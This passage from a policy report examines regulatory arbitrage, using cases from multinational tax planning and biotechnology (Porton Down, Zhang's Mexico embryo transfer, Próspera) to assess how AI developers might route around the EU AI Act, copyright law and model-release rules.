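Even with the minimum tax, the company in the example saves $30 million a year by moving on paper, down from $60 million. Over five years it saves $150 million, far more than the $20 million that a paper move cost in the first section's test. The minimum tax rules came into force in the EU, Britain, Japan and other countries in 2024, too late to affect the latest estimates of profit shifting.

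Governments can also still compete to attract the business itself. Since January 2026 the rules have allowed companies to keep certain tax incentives for spending or production, up to a cap. The cap is normally 5.5 per cent of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of physical assets in the country, whichever is greater. If a developer builds a $10 billion data centre and writes it off evenly over five years, depreciation is $2 billion a year. A government could then offer up to $110 million a year in tax incentives without triggering the top-up. Researchers studying whether an AI law drove a data centre abroad will have to allow for incentives of that size.

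### The exemption for American companies

The United States did not adopt the minimum tax, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax aimed at countries that applied it to American companies. That June the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the minimum tax, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. In January 2026 the OECD announced that 147 countries and territories had accepted a similar arrangement.

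Under this "side-by-side" system, a group headquartered in a country with strong enough minimum taxes of its own is exempt from top-ups by its parent's country and by other countries where it operates. The exemption applies to financial years from 1 January 2026, and only the United States qualified at the time of the agreement, according to the accounting network RSM (2026). American groups still have to pay domestic top-up taxes. If the company in the example were American, it would still pay 15 per cent in a low-tax country that had introduced a domestic top-up. In a low-tax country without one, it would pay 5 per cent, plus whatever it owed under American rules on foreign income.

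In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a brief from an American campaign group, Milin and Georges (2026) argue that the system is still better than abandoning the tax. That seems right, because domestic top-up taxes account for most of the minimum tax's effect wherever low-tax countries adopt them. But the exemption also gives other multinationals a reason to acquire an American parent. The OECD's members have promised a review by 2029 that will look for inversions, among other things.

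The bargain is a bad sign for any AI scheme that depends on other countries regulating American developers. The United States obtained an exemption from a system that over 130 countries had agreed to, largely by threatening to tax investors from those countries.

### Model weights as intellectual property

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. A developer can store them in a file and assign its rights in that file to a foreign subsidiary, much as a software company assigns its rights in a program. Gidron and colleagues already list algorithms among the assets that multinationals move to tax havens. New weights may be especially easy to undervalue, because nobody knows at first how much a model will earn or how soon a better one will replace it.

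Moving assets or profits to another company by contract works much less well for avoiding safety duties than for avoiding tax. Profit belongs to whichever company the contracts assign it to, so changing the contracts changes who owes the tax. A duty to test a model can instead depend on who trains it, who sells it or who controls the people doing either. Suppose the chatbot developer in the earlier example assigned its weights to a subsidiary in India. A Norwegian statute covering anyone who offers a chatbot in Norway would still apply, and so would one covering large training runs in Norwegian data centres. The transfer would help the developer only if the statute applied to the model's legal owner, and a competent drafter would avoid that.

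Ownership could still matter in two limited cases. If a law applied only above a certain revenue and counted each company separately, a developer might avoid it by putting its model in a subsidiary that earned very little. A regulator would also struggle to collect a fine from an owner with no other assets. Lawmakers can deal with both problems by considering the whole corporate group, as the minimum tax does for its revenue threshold and the GDPR does for its cap on fines.

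The top-up idea is harder to apply to AI. A country where a developer sells its model could require any tests that the home state had not, which would remove much of the advantage of a lax home state. But a government can collect a tax a year late without losing much, whereas a safety test may be useless once a dangerous model is in use, so the country would have to act before the sale. If the developer used the model only internally, there would be no sale to block, and other governments would have very little leverage.

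## Biotechnology: research and treatments taken to other countries

Multinationals shift profits without moving people, but in biotechnology scientists, patients and materials have crossed borders, usually after a government prohibited a kind of work, made it very hard to do or stopped paying for it.

### A month at Porton Down

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for splicing genes from one organism into another. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern 1995) describes the containment levels they set, from P1, which was close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which was equivalent to a military germ warfare laboratory. Putting natural human genes into bacteria required P4.

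By the summer of 1978, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had made bacteria produce rat insulin and wanted to do the same with human insulin, which would be a valuable medicine. They needed a P4 laboratory, but these were very hard to get into, so Gilbert and three colleagues arranged a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. Biogen, a new biotechnology company, paid for it. Gilbert recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* that they flew over with all their materials, "a laboratory in a kit".

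The experiment failed because a trace of rat DNA had got into the human material before the team left home. They ended up with the code for rat insulin, which they had already cloned.

The team seems to have gone to Britain mainly because it needed a laboratory that would take them, and probably not for weaker rules. Chira (1978), in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper, attributed the trip to "less stringent regulations" there. But Gilbert describes showering in and out, changing all his clothes and keeping gas masks within reach, as P4 required. Axel Ullrich, who worked on insulin at the University of California, San Francisco, is a better example of someone seeking lighter rules. The drug company Eli Lilly sent him to one of its sites in France, where Stern says the containment rules were slightly laxer. His materials were also contaminated on the way.

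The start-up Genentech beat them both without leaving California. It built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. The guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so the company's scientists could work in a leased warehouse, and on 24 August 1978 they and their partners got bacteria to make human insulin. When a rule covers only one method, switching methods may be easier than moving to another country. An AI law that applies above a set amount of training computation gives developers a similar reason to stay just below that amount.

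The NIH loosened its guidelines in December 1978, so even a successful trip to Porton Down would have gained the Harvard group only a few months.

Two years later Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put modified DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, explains why this broke American rules even though he did it abroad. The gene-splicing guidelines covered any molecule made with federal research money, and the rules on human subjects covered researchers at institutions that had signed an agreement with the government, wherever they did the research. Cline resigned as head of his department, and several of his grants were cut short. For three years he also had to attach the investigators' report to certain funding applications.

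The US government could punish Cline because he wanted to keep working in America with federal money. It would have had much less power over a scientist who emigrated permanently.

### An embryo shipped to Guadalajara

Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. A mother with faulty mitochondria can avoid passing them on if doctors replace the main genetic material in a donor's egg with that from her own. John Zhang, who runs the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, used this technique for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. His team treated five eggs and got one embryo with normal chromosomes, according to *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, a legal analysis of the case. The mother gave birth to a boy on 6 April 2016.

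Zhang's team manipulated the eggs in New York, froze the embryo and shipped it to an affiliated clinic in Guadalajara, which transferred it to the mother. A team member told the press that Mexico had "no rules" on the technique. According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a 2022 comparison of national laws on reproductive technology, that was wrong. Mexico's federal rules allow research on assisted reproduction only to treat infertility, so they might well have prohibited a procedure meant to prevent disease. But Mexican law did not apply to the regulated step, which took place in New York. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017) had to publish a correction to their legal analysis when Zhang's team revealed where that step had been done.

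American law did apply to the work done in New York. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2017) wrote to Zhang that the embryo counted as a biological drug, that testing it on people required FDA permission, and that he had exported it without a valid exemption. It added that since December 2015 Congress had barred it from accepting applications for such trials.

That bar cannot explain the trip to Mexico, because a birth in early April 2016 implies an embryo transfer in about July 2015, five months before Congress acted. Zhang avoided an application to the FDA, which would have been slow and might have failed.

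The FDA threatened no specific penalty in its letter and had taken no further action when the 2022 comparison appeared. Zhang had promised in April 2016 not to use the technique again in the United States to support procedures abroad without permission, but he kept advertising it. Gizmodo reported that he planned to charge up to $100,000. His team then joined a clinic in Kyiv that offered a related technique for about $8,000 to Ukrainians and $15,000 to foreigners.

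Some governments closed regulatory gaps faster. In 2003 a team that included Zhang reported a pregnancy in China from the Kyiv technique, and the country's health ministry quickly prohibited the technique as a treatment for infertility.

Research taken abroad can still be subject to oversight. To try the technique in Spain, the Spanish company Embryotools would have needed a favourable report from a national commission and then approval from regional or local authorities. It worked with a clinic in Athens instead, and the Greek regulator approved a trial that recruited 25 people and led to at least five births. The team said it would seek Spanish approval once it had results. This was still jurisdiction shopping, but the company went to another regulator and produced evidence that Spanish authorities could use.

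### Gene therapy on Roatán

Próspera is a privately run town on the Honduran island of Roatán. It operates under a law that let special zones write many of their own rules, and it advertises its "flexible" regulation to biotechnology companies. *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging* (Fattorini, 2025) describes two companies that came. Minicircle, headquartered in Austin, Texas, set up a clinical site there in 2021, and Unlimited Bio incorporated there in 2024.

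Neither company needed to move much, because the treatments are injections. CenterWatch's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy*, the listing for one trial on the island, states that participants are injected outside the FDA's jurisdiction and that staff in the United States only measure them before and after. The patients do most of the travelling. Bloomberg Law's *Medical Tourists Go to Honduras for a Supposed Fountain of Youth* (2023) described visitors who flew in for Minicircle's therapy, and the head of Unlimited Bio told Pharmaceutical Technology that most of his patients come from outside Honduras.

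The companies cannot sell the treatments in the United States without FDA approval, and Pharmaceutical Technology reported doubts that the agency would accept data from Próspera. Their market is therefore limited to people who can afford to fly there. That may be enough for a small company selling an anti-ageing injection, but a maker of heart drugs would not give up the US market for it.

Próspera's legal position is also insecure. On 20 September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled by a majority that the law behind the zones was unconstitutional. Stabroek News' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024) reported that the ruling prohibited new zones, but the court still had to explain what would happen to existing ones. An earlier court had upheld the zones. Astral Codex Ten's *Model City Monday 2/3/25* (2025), a blog commentary, attributes the reversal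 to a change of government, which gave the new ruling party a chance to fill the court.

Próspera ZEDE, the zone's administration, argues that the ruling can't apply retroactively and that a trade treaty with the United States guarantees its legal framework for 50 years. The zone's developers had already begun arbitration against Honduras under that treaty in December 2022. They are claiming about $10.7 billion, more than a quarter of Honduras's annual GDP. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) found the zone still expanding in June 2026 despite the ruling.

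A company that moves to a country for its lighter regulation depends on that country's politics as well as its current law. Minicircle has begun to spread that risk. *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch* (Flook, 2026) reports that the company will offer its next treatment in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama.

Gilbert, Zhang and Minicircle could all move easily because a few people did the work and the materials fitted in luggage or a freezer box. A frontier training run is far harder to relocate because it needs a data centre full of specialised chips. But a finished model is easier to carry than an embryo, and a few researchers could take a copy abroad to run an experiment their own country prohibited. A law against such experiments would have to cover the researchers or their employer wherever they worked, as the US rules did with Cline.

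### BASF moves a headquarters

BASF, the German chemical company, announced a much larger move on 16 January 2012. It would transfer the headquarters of its plant biotechnology division from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, and stop developing crops meant only for European fields. A board member blamed a "lack of acceptance" among European consumers, farmers and politicians. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) reported that the company had spent 13 years getting EU approval for one potato, Amflora, and that its test fields in Germany needed constant guards.

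According to company figures in PotatoPro's *BASF stops development of GM Potatoes* (2012), BASF would transfer 123 jobs from two German sites, mainly to Raleigh, and cut another 78. The company put the total loss in Europe at 140 jobs, so about 61 of the transferred jobs (123 + 78 − 140) must have gone to other European sites. It also promised to strengthen its laboratories in Ghent and Berlin and praised the universities there.

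Much of the research stayed in Europe for years. In 2013 BASF still ran its work on fungus-resistant soybeans from Limburgerhof, according to BASF (2013). In 2016 it decided to cut about half of its 700 plant biotechnology research jobs, and BASF (2016) listed 180 of the cuts in Europe and 140 in North America. At least a quarter of the researchers were therefore still in Europe four years after the headquarters left, and probably many more, because the Berlin, Ghent and Limburgerhof sites stayed open.

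BASF's move to North Carolina did not avoid any European rule. The EU requires approval for a genetically modified crop before farmers can plant it, wherever a company designed it. BASF at first continued its applications for potatoes, then dropped them in January 2013 because of regulatory uncertainty and threats to destroy its fields. The move brought BASF closer to its customers, since it expected to sell its crops mainly in North and South America. It already had a site near Raleigh, where the division had worked since 1998, according to BASF (2012).

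Under the earlier test of whether relocating is worthwhile, a rule that applies to everything sold in a market gives a company no reason to move while it keeps selling there. But once BASF had given up on selling genetically modified crops to European farmers, it had less reason to keep managers near them. Regulation and public hostility can push research abroad indirectly by shrinking a market, though it is hard to say how much the law contributed in this case. The potatoes might have failed even under much lighter rules, because many Europeans did not want them.

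### The limits on stem-cell funding

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed on that date, but they could still make and study new lines with private money. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

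Many people predicted that large numbers of researchers would leave the United States. The best-known researcher to leave was Roger Pedersen, who moved from San Francisco to Cambridge, England. He announced his move a few weeks before Bush's decision, so the decision could not have caused it, though uncertainty about federal funding may have contributed.

Levine's *Research Policy and the Mobility of US Stem Cell Scientists* (2006) compared job offers to American stem-cell scientists with offers to biomedical scientists in less disputed fields, and found that the stem-cell scientists were more likely to have offers from abroad. This is evidence that foreign universities saw an opportunity, but many people turn down job offers, and researchers in a fashionable new field would probably get more of them anyway.

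*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured research output by tracking how often later papers by American and foreign scientists cited the founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. It compared these citations with citations to similar papers in fields the policy did not affect, notably RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that dates from the same period. If the American share fell only for stem cells and only after 2001, the policy was the likely cause.

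They estimated that American scientists published 35 to 40 per cent fewer papers building on this work than they otherwise would have. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and then the gap narrowed. Scientists at elite American universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners led the recovery.

Working with a foreign partner is easier than moving, because the American scientist keeps a job and a laboratory while the partner does the work that federal money can't pay for. Money from other sources also helped scientists stay in the United States. Harvard scientists had created 17 new cell lines with private funds by 2004, and that November Californians voted for $3 billion in state bonds for stem-cell research. Universities without rich donors had fewer options, which fits the finding that elite institutions recovered first.

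The study measures where the research appeared, so it can't show how many scientists emigrated. But such a quick recovery would be hard to explain if most of the missing work had been lost to emigration. The lesson for AI is limited because frontier developers mostly use private money, so a cut in public funding would hardly affect them, while a ban would also cover the kind of work that private donors rescued in this case.

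### Europe's share of clinical trials

Drug companies choose where to test their medicines. The consultancy IQVIA, in *Assessing the Clinical Trial Ecosystem in Europe* (2024), found that the European Economic Area's share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22 per cent in 2013 to 12 per cent in 2023, while the number of trials worldwide rose by about 38 per cent. The European drug industry's trade association, EFPIA, and its vaccine arm paid for the study while lobbying the EU over new pharmaceutical laws.

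If Europe had kept the same number of trials while the world total grew by 38 per cent, its share would have fallen to about 16 per cent (22 / 1.38). Six of the ten percentage points Europe lost therefore reflect growth elsewhere, and the other four reflect a fall of about a quarter in the number of European trials.

Much of the growth in trials outside Europe happened in China, where a young drug industry tests its own products on local patients. Those trials were never going to take place in Europe, so the fall in Europe's own numbers is better evidence against its rules. Until 2022, a company running a trial in ten EU countries had to apply separately in each. In its 2012 proposal to replace that system, the European Commission reported that applications had fallen by 25 per cent between 2007 and 2011, though it warned against blaming the old law alone. Costs, slow hospital contracts and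 the supply of suitable patients also matter. Spain became one of Europe's leading trial sites under the same EU law, partly by speeding up its own approvals, so national administration must explain some of the difference between countries.

A trial is easier to move than a laboratory, because a company can hire hospitals almost anywhere. But the regulator in the country where the company wants to sell the drug decides whether the results are good enough. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner Innovent had tested only in China, and asked for a trial across several countries. The FDA's power to reject foreign trial results also makes Próspera unattractive to anyone who hopes to sell a mainstream medicine in the United States.

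### The Cartagena Protocol

The main treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, also lets the importing country decide whether to accept a product. Governments adopted it in January 2000, and it entered into force in September 2003. It has more than 170 parties, and its rules for seeds differ from its rules for food.

For organisms that people will release into the environment, such as seeds for planting, the procedure is called advance informed agreement:

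1. Before the first shipment, the exporter notifies the importing country and supplies a risk assessment.
2. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice.
3. Within 270 days of the notice, it approves the import, prohibits it, asks for more information or gives itself more time.
4. If it doesn't reply, the exporter may not treat its silence as consent.

The procedure is lighter for crops meant for food, animal feed or processing. A country that approves such a crop for its own market must tell the others through a shared database within 15 days, and each importing country then decides under its own law. In both cases a country may refuse the import even if the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain.

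The United States grows more modified crops than any other country but is not a party to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. Only parties to the UN's biodiversity convention can join, and the Senate never ratified that convention. American exporters still have to meet importing countries' rules. In 2010 the seed company Syngenta began selling American farmers an insect-resistant maize that China had not approved. China started turning away American maize cargoes in November 2013 after finding traces of the variety, and did not approve it until December 2014. Farmers, including many who had never planted the seed, sued Syngenta over lost sales and lower prices, and in 2017 the company agreed to pay $1.51 billion.

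Other companies became careful. Monsanto had US clearance for a new soybean in January 2015 but held back its full launch until China approved imports a year later. Brazil approved a soybean developed by BASF for planting at the end of 2009, but two years later the company was still waiting for approval in important export markets. Moving a laboratory would not have helped any of these companies, because they needed approval from the countries that would import the crops.

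The Protocol was only partly responsible. China applied its own biosafety law and could have done so without the treaty. It had this much power because it was a very large buyer, and a seed company might ignore a small country. The Protocol probably matters more to small countries, since it gives them the right to advance notice, a risk assessment they don't have to pay for and a rule that protects them when an understaffed ministry fails to answer. The AI convention gives a country like Norway none of these. A developer doesn't have to notify the government before offering a chatbot there, and the treaty doesn't stop a company from treating silence as permission.

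Trade law can limit a country's freedom to refuse imports. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina, and found that the EU had unduly delayed approving genetically modified crops. The EU cited the Protocol, but the panel declined to take it into account because it did not bind all the countries in the dispute. A state that blocked an American AI model on safety grounds might face a similar complaint, and the AI convention would be a weak defence unless the United States had ratified it.

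## The European Union: models withheld from a market the law follows

The EU has power over AI developers because its market is large, much as China could hold up American soybeans because it bought so many of them. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, binds companies that sell in Europe, wherever they are based. Developers therefore gain very little by moving, and they have usually responded to European rules by launching products late in Europe or not at all.

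### Whom the Act binds

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and offers it under its own name. It places the model on the market when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, whether or not it charges. The European Commission's examples of this, listed by the law firm Freshfields, include downloads, phone apps, website chatbots and connections that let other companies' software use the model.

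A developer that re-registers in Singapore or trains its models in Texas therefore keeps all its duties in Europe. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, wherever the training took place.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before selling a model there. The representative keeps the technical documents and deals with the regulator. Models under a free and open licence are exempt from this rule unless they carry systemic risk. Some American groups don't need a representative because they sell through a European subsidiary. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the Act requires, names Meta's Irish company as the provider of its Muse Spark model. Under the Act, unlike in data protection law, a provider's choice of address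 does not affect who enforces the rules.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, require developers to reduce their models' risks, and have models restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve.

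A developer can reliably avoid the law only by staying off the EU market. Suppose the EU provides a fifth of a developer's turnover, and the developer keeps 30 per cent of those sales as profit. Leaving would cost it 6 per cent of its turnover every year (0.2 × 0.3), twice the maximum fine. If the EU's share were a tenth and the margin 20 per cent, leaving would cost only 2 per cent, and a developer that expected the maximum fine every year would save money by leaving. The relevant margin is the one on extra sales, which can be high even at a company that loses money overall, because it has already paid for the training. Complying would almost certainly be cheaper than either leaving or paying the fine.

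### What 375 releases show

The best evidence on withholding comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The study compares each release in the EU and the UK with the same release in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

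The study found that 11 per cent of releases reached the EU late or not at all, against 7 per cent for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. The total of 68 cases apparently counts a model twice if it was late or missing in both places, since 11 per cent of the 375 releases is about 41 and 7 per cent is about 26.

The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases (82 per cent) mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the question of whether developers may train on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models.

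The delays seldom kept Europeans from the best model at the time. UK users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. EU users waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic left the EU out of the web app launch for Claude 3 Opus. European software companies could still build on the model from the first day.

The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten of the 96 months, and the Commission could not enforce them during that time.

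Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026 the four companies held back no publicly released model from the EU or the UK, though they offered several models only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had become better at compliance and keener to sell everywhere, and because regulators had explained how data protection law applies to language models. By June 2026 American national security policy may have been the larger obstacle to European access, since a US order that month led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

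### How much of the gap is the law's doing

The study is weakest in attributing causes. Its public sources are mostly company statements, which are weak evidence when the company is lobbying against the law. The 56 cases are therefore better read as those in which regulation was the most plausible public explanation. The headline rates are more reliable because they are based on launch dates, but they count a minor model the same as a flagship and a short delay the same as a refusal to launch.

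In at least one case, the regulator confirmed that privacy concerns had delayed a launch. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and the UK in March 2023 and planned to bring it to the EU that June. The Irish data protection authority objected that Google had not explained how it would protect users' privacy, and Google put off the launch until July, when it added new privacy notices and controls.

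The UK's data protection law is nearly the same as the EU's, so if the text of the law were the whole problem, the two rates should be about equal. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. Arnal (2025) had already made a similar argument in *AI at Risk in the EU*, blaming how member states apply the data protection rules and their contradictory interpretations. Her main example is Meta's pause in training on public posts, which ended in the UK in September 2024 but in the EU only in May 2025.

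Some of the difference must have other causes. Launching in Britain takes no translation, while the EU has 24 official languages. The EU also has a separate law on the largest technology platforms, the Digital Markets Act. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the act among the reasons companies commonly give for late launches. Apple cited it in 2024 when it kept its new AI features off European iPhones.

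A count of language models leaves out products like Apple's. Fortune (2025) reported that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, and that Google, Microsoft and Meta had also delayed AI products there. The rate of withholding across all AI products could be higher than 11 per cent, especially since images and video seem to cause the most difficulty.

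### Since enforcement began

When the Commission's powers took effect, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, expected that some advanced models might reach Europe a few weeks late while companies finished their compliance work. The clearest case since then is Meta's Muse agent, which can book travel or buy things for its user. It opened in the United States on 8 September 2026 and had more than 11 million users there and in Canada by early November (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*). *Meet Muse* (Meta, 2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December, and *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the British launch came two weeks earlier.

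The table compares the wait with three older ones, counting from the American launch.

| Product | Developer | Wait in the UK | Wait in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (2023) | Google | None | 114 days |
| Claude 3 Opus web app (2024) | Anthropic | None | 71 days |
| Sora (2024) | OpenAI | 81 days | 81 days |
| Muse agent (2026) | Meta | About 76 days | 90 days |

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act probably explains no more than about two weeks of Meta's ninety days. Even that may be too much, because companies often launch in one country at a time for commercial reasons. The rules on models are also unlikely to have delayed the product, since Muse Spark, the model behind the agent, had been on the EU market since 8 April. One product is weak evidence, and a full count of releases since August 2026 would be much stronger.

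The EU also got access to Anthropic's most powerful model three months late, Euronews reported in September (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). This was apparently Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, and one of the models it had pulled under the June order. European law is a poor explanation for the delay.

### Meta's licences

Meta used a contract to withhold some of its Llama models in the EU, although developers can download the weights and run the models themselves. In July 2024 it said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its dispute with European regulators at the time was over training on users' posts, not the AI Act.

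Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights in the multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. This restriction does not apply to people who use a product built on the models. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build a product on the models and sell it in the EU, and may even have developers in its EU office do the work.

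A London start-up can build a photo-editing app on Llama 4 and sell it in Paris, but a Paris start-up cannot build the same app. The exclusion therefore hurts European developers, while European consumers can still use products built on the model. A French founder who wanted to use Llama would have a reason to run the company from London. An address in Delaware would not help, because eligibility under Meta's licence depends on a company's principal place of business.

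It is hard to identify the legal risk this exclusion avoids. The law firm Weil advises American providers who want to stay outside the AI Act to expressly exclude EU use in their contracts, but Meta's terms expressly allow it. Perhaps Meta wanted to limit its direct dealings with people in the EU while the argument over training data continued. The exclusion also made the drawbacks of regulation visible to European developers, which was useful to a company lobbying for looser rules.

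Meta has since dropped the restriction for at least one new model. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, which is also multimodal, under Apache 2.0, a standard open licence with no territorial limits. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a model for people to run on their own machines. The release came eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so fear of the AI Act is unlikely to explain the earlier exclusion.

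### OpenAI's threat to leave

In May 2023, while the European Parliament was working on the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He worried that the law would class ChatGPT's underlying models as high-risk. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, accused him of attempting blackmail. Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

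OpenAI opened its Dublin office four months later, and in 2025 it signed the voluntary code that accompanies the Act, so the threat was a poor predictor of what the company would do. It may still have worked as lobbying, since the final Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default and gives them a separate, lighter set of duties. But OpenAI had argued privately for that result in 2022, well before the threat. France, Germany and Italy pushed hard for lighter rules on models in late 2023, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. Their pressure is the better explanation because they had votes on the law.

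### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for models are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. The code appeared in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk.

Companies opt in to the Code by signing it. As with the AI convention's rule on private actors, the duty binds everyone and the choice is only about how to meet it. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies.

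About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to demonstrate its transparency and copyright compliance separately. It complained that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of the big Chinese developers was on the first list.

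Refusing to sign the Code carries no penalty in itself. The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and it has told companies that do not sign to expect more requests for information. It must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. For the first year, it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

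Those are fairly mild inducements, and yet nearly every leading Western developer accepted. Compare the World Court's optional clause, which 39 per cent of states accept. A state that ignores the clause has no duty to appear in court, whereas a developer that ignores the Code still has to satisfy the Act, and has to work out how without the Commission's instructions. Most developers also had safety policies similar to what the Code asks for, so signing changed less for them than it might have. (The same was true of governments that picked the paragraphs of the Social Charter their laws already met.)

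A company can refuse the Code and stay in the market, as Meta has. Meta published the training summary for Muse Spark, as the Act requires, and launched its agent across the EU. The consequences of refusing will become clear only if the Commission opens a formal case against a company that did not sign.

### Copyright and the place of training

Copyright is the area where moving training can change which law applies. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, a London company, in the English High Court for copying millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability had trained the model on rented computers in the United States. UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, and Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial in June 2025 because it lacked evidence that any training had taken place there.

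Getty kept a narrower claim, that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country by offering the finished model to British users. The judge rejected it in November 2025. She accepted that something intangible could count as an infringing copy, but held that the model's weights did not, since they do not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only on some early images that infringed its trade marks by carrying its watermark. In December it got permission to appeal on the copyright point.

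A British company can therefore sell British customers a model trained on British photographs and owe nothing under British copyright law for the training, because the computers were in America. Most of the cloud capacity that AI companies rent is in the United States, so training there doesn't by itself amount to jurisdiction shopping. Getty has also sued Stability there, so the company exchanged British copyright law for American copyright law.

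The AI Act requires every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect authors' reservations of rights against text and data mining. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage by training in a country with lower standards.

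Suppose a developer trains in Texas on a million European news articles whose publishers have reserved their rights. Under ordinary copyright rules, a French publisher would struggle to sue in France over copies made in Texas. Under the Act, the Commission can ask the developer for its copyright policy and fine it for not having one or not following it, but the publisher gets no damages. The Act's preamble guides its interpretation but doesn't create duties, and the developer might argue that EU copyright law never applied to copying in Texas, so its policy doesn't need to cover that copying. Nobody has yet tested that argument in court.

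A finished model can also expose its developer to copyright liability. A week after the Getty judgment, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about German song lyrics. It held that a model that has memorised the lyrics and can repeat them contains a copy of them. If higher courts agree, training abroad would protect a developer much less, at least for works that the model can reproduce.

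### Avoiding the Act without leaving

A company that wants to keep selling in Europe can also look for a lighter category within the Act. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, classify the ways of doing this. They concentrate on conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, for which they use the word "avoision". Their classification has three levels, according to how much of the Act a company escapes:

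- **Scope.** The company arranges its product, or the product's connection to the EU market, so that the Act does not apply at all. The precedent they give is seed producers who altered crops with radiation and chemicals, because the EU's rules covered only genetic modification.
- **Exemptions.** The company fits itself into an exception, such as those for scientific research and open-source models. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules.
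- **Categories.** The company accepts that the Act applies but seeks a class with lighter duties. Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that American environmental rules would treat it as a light truck.

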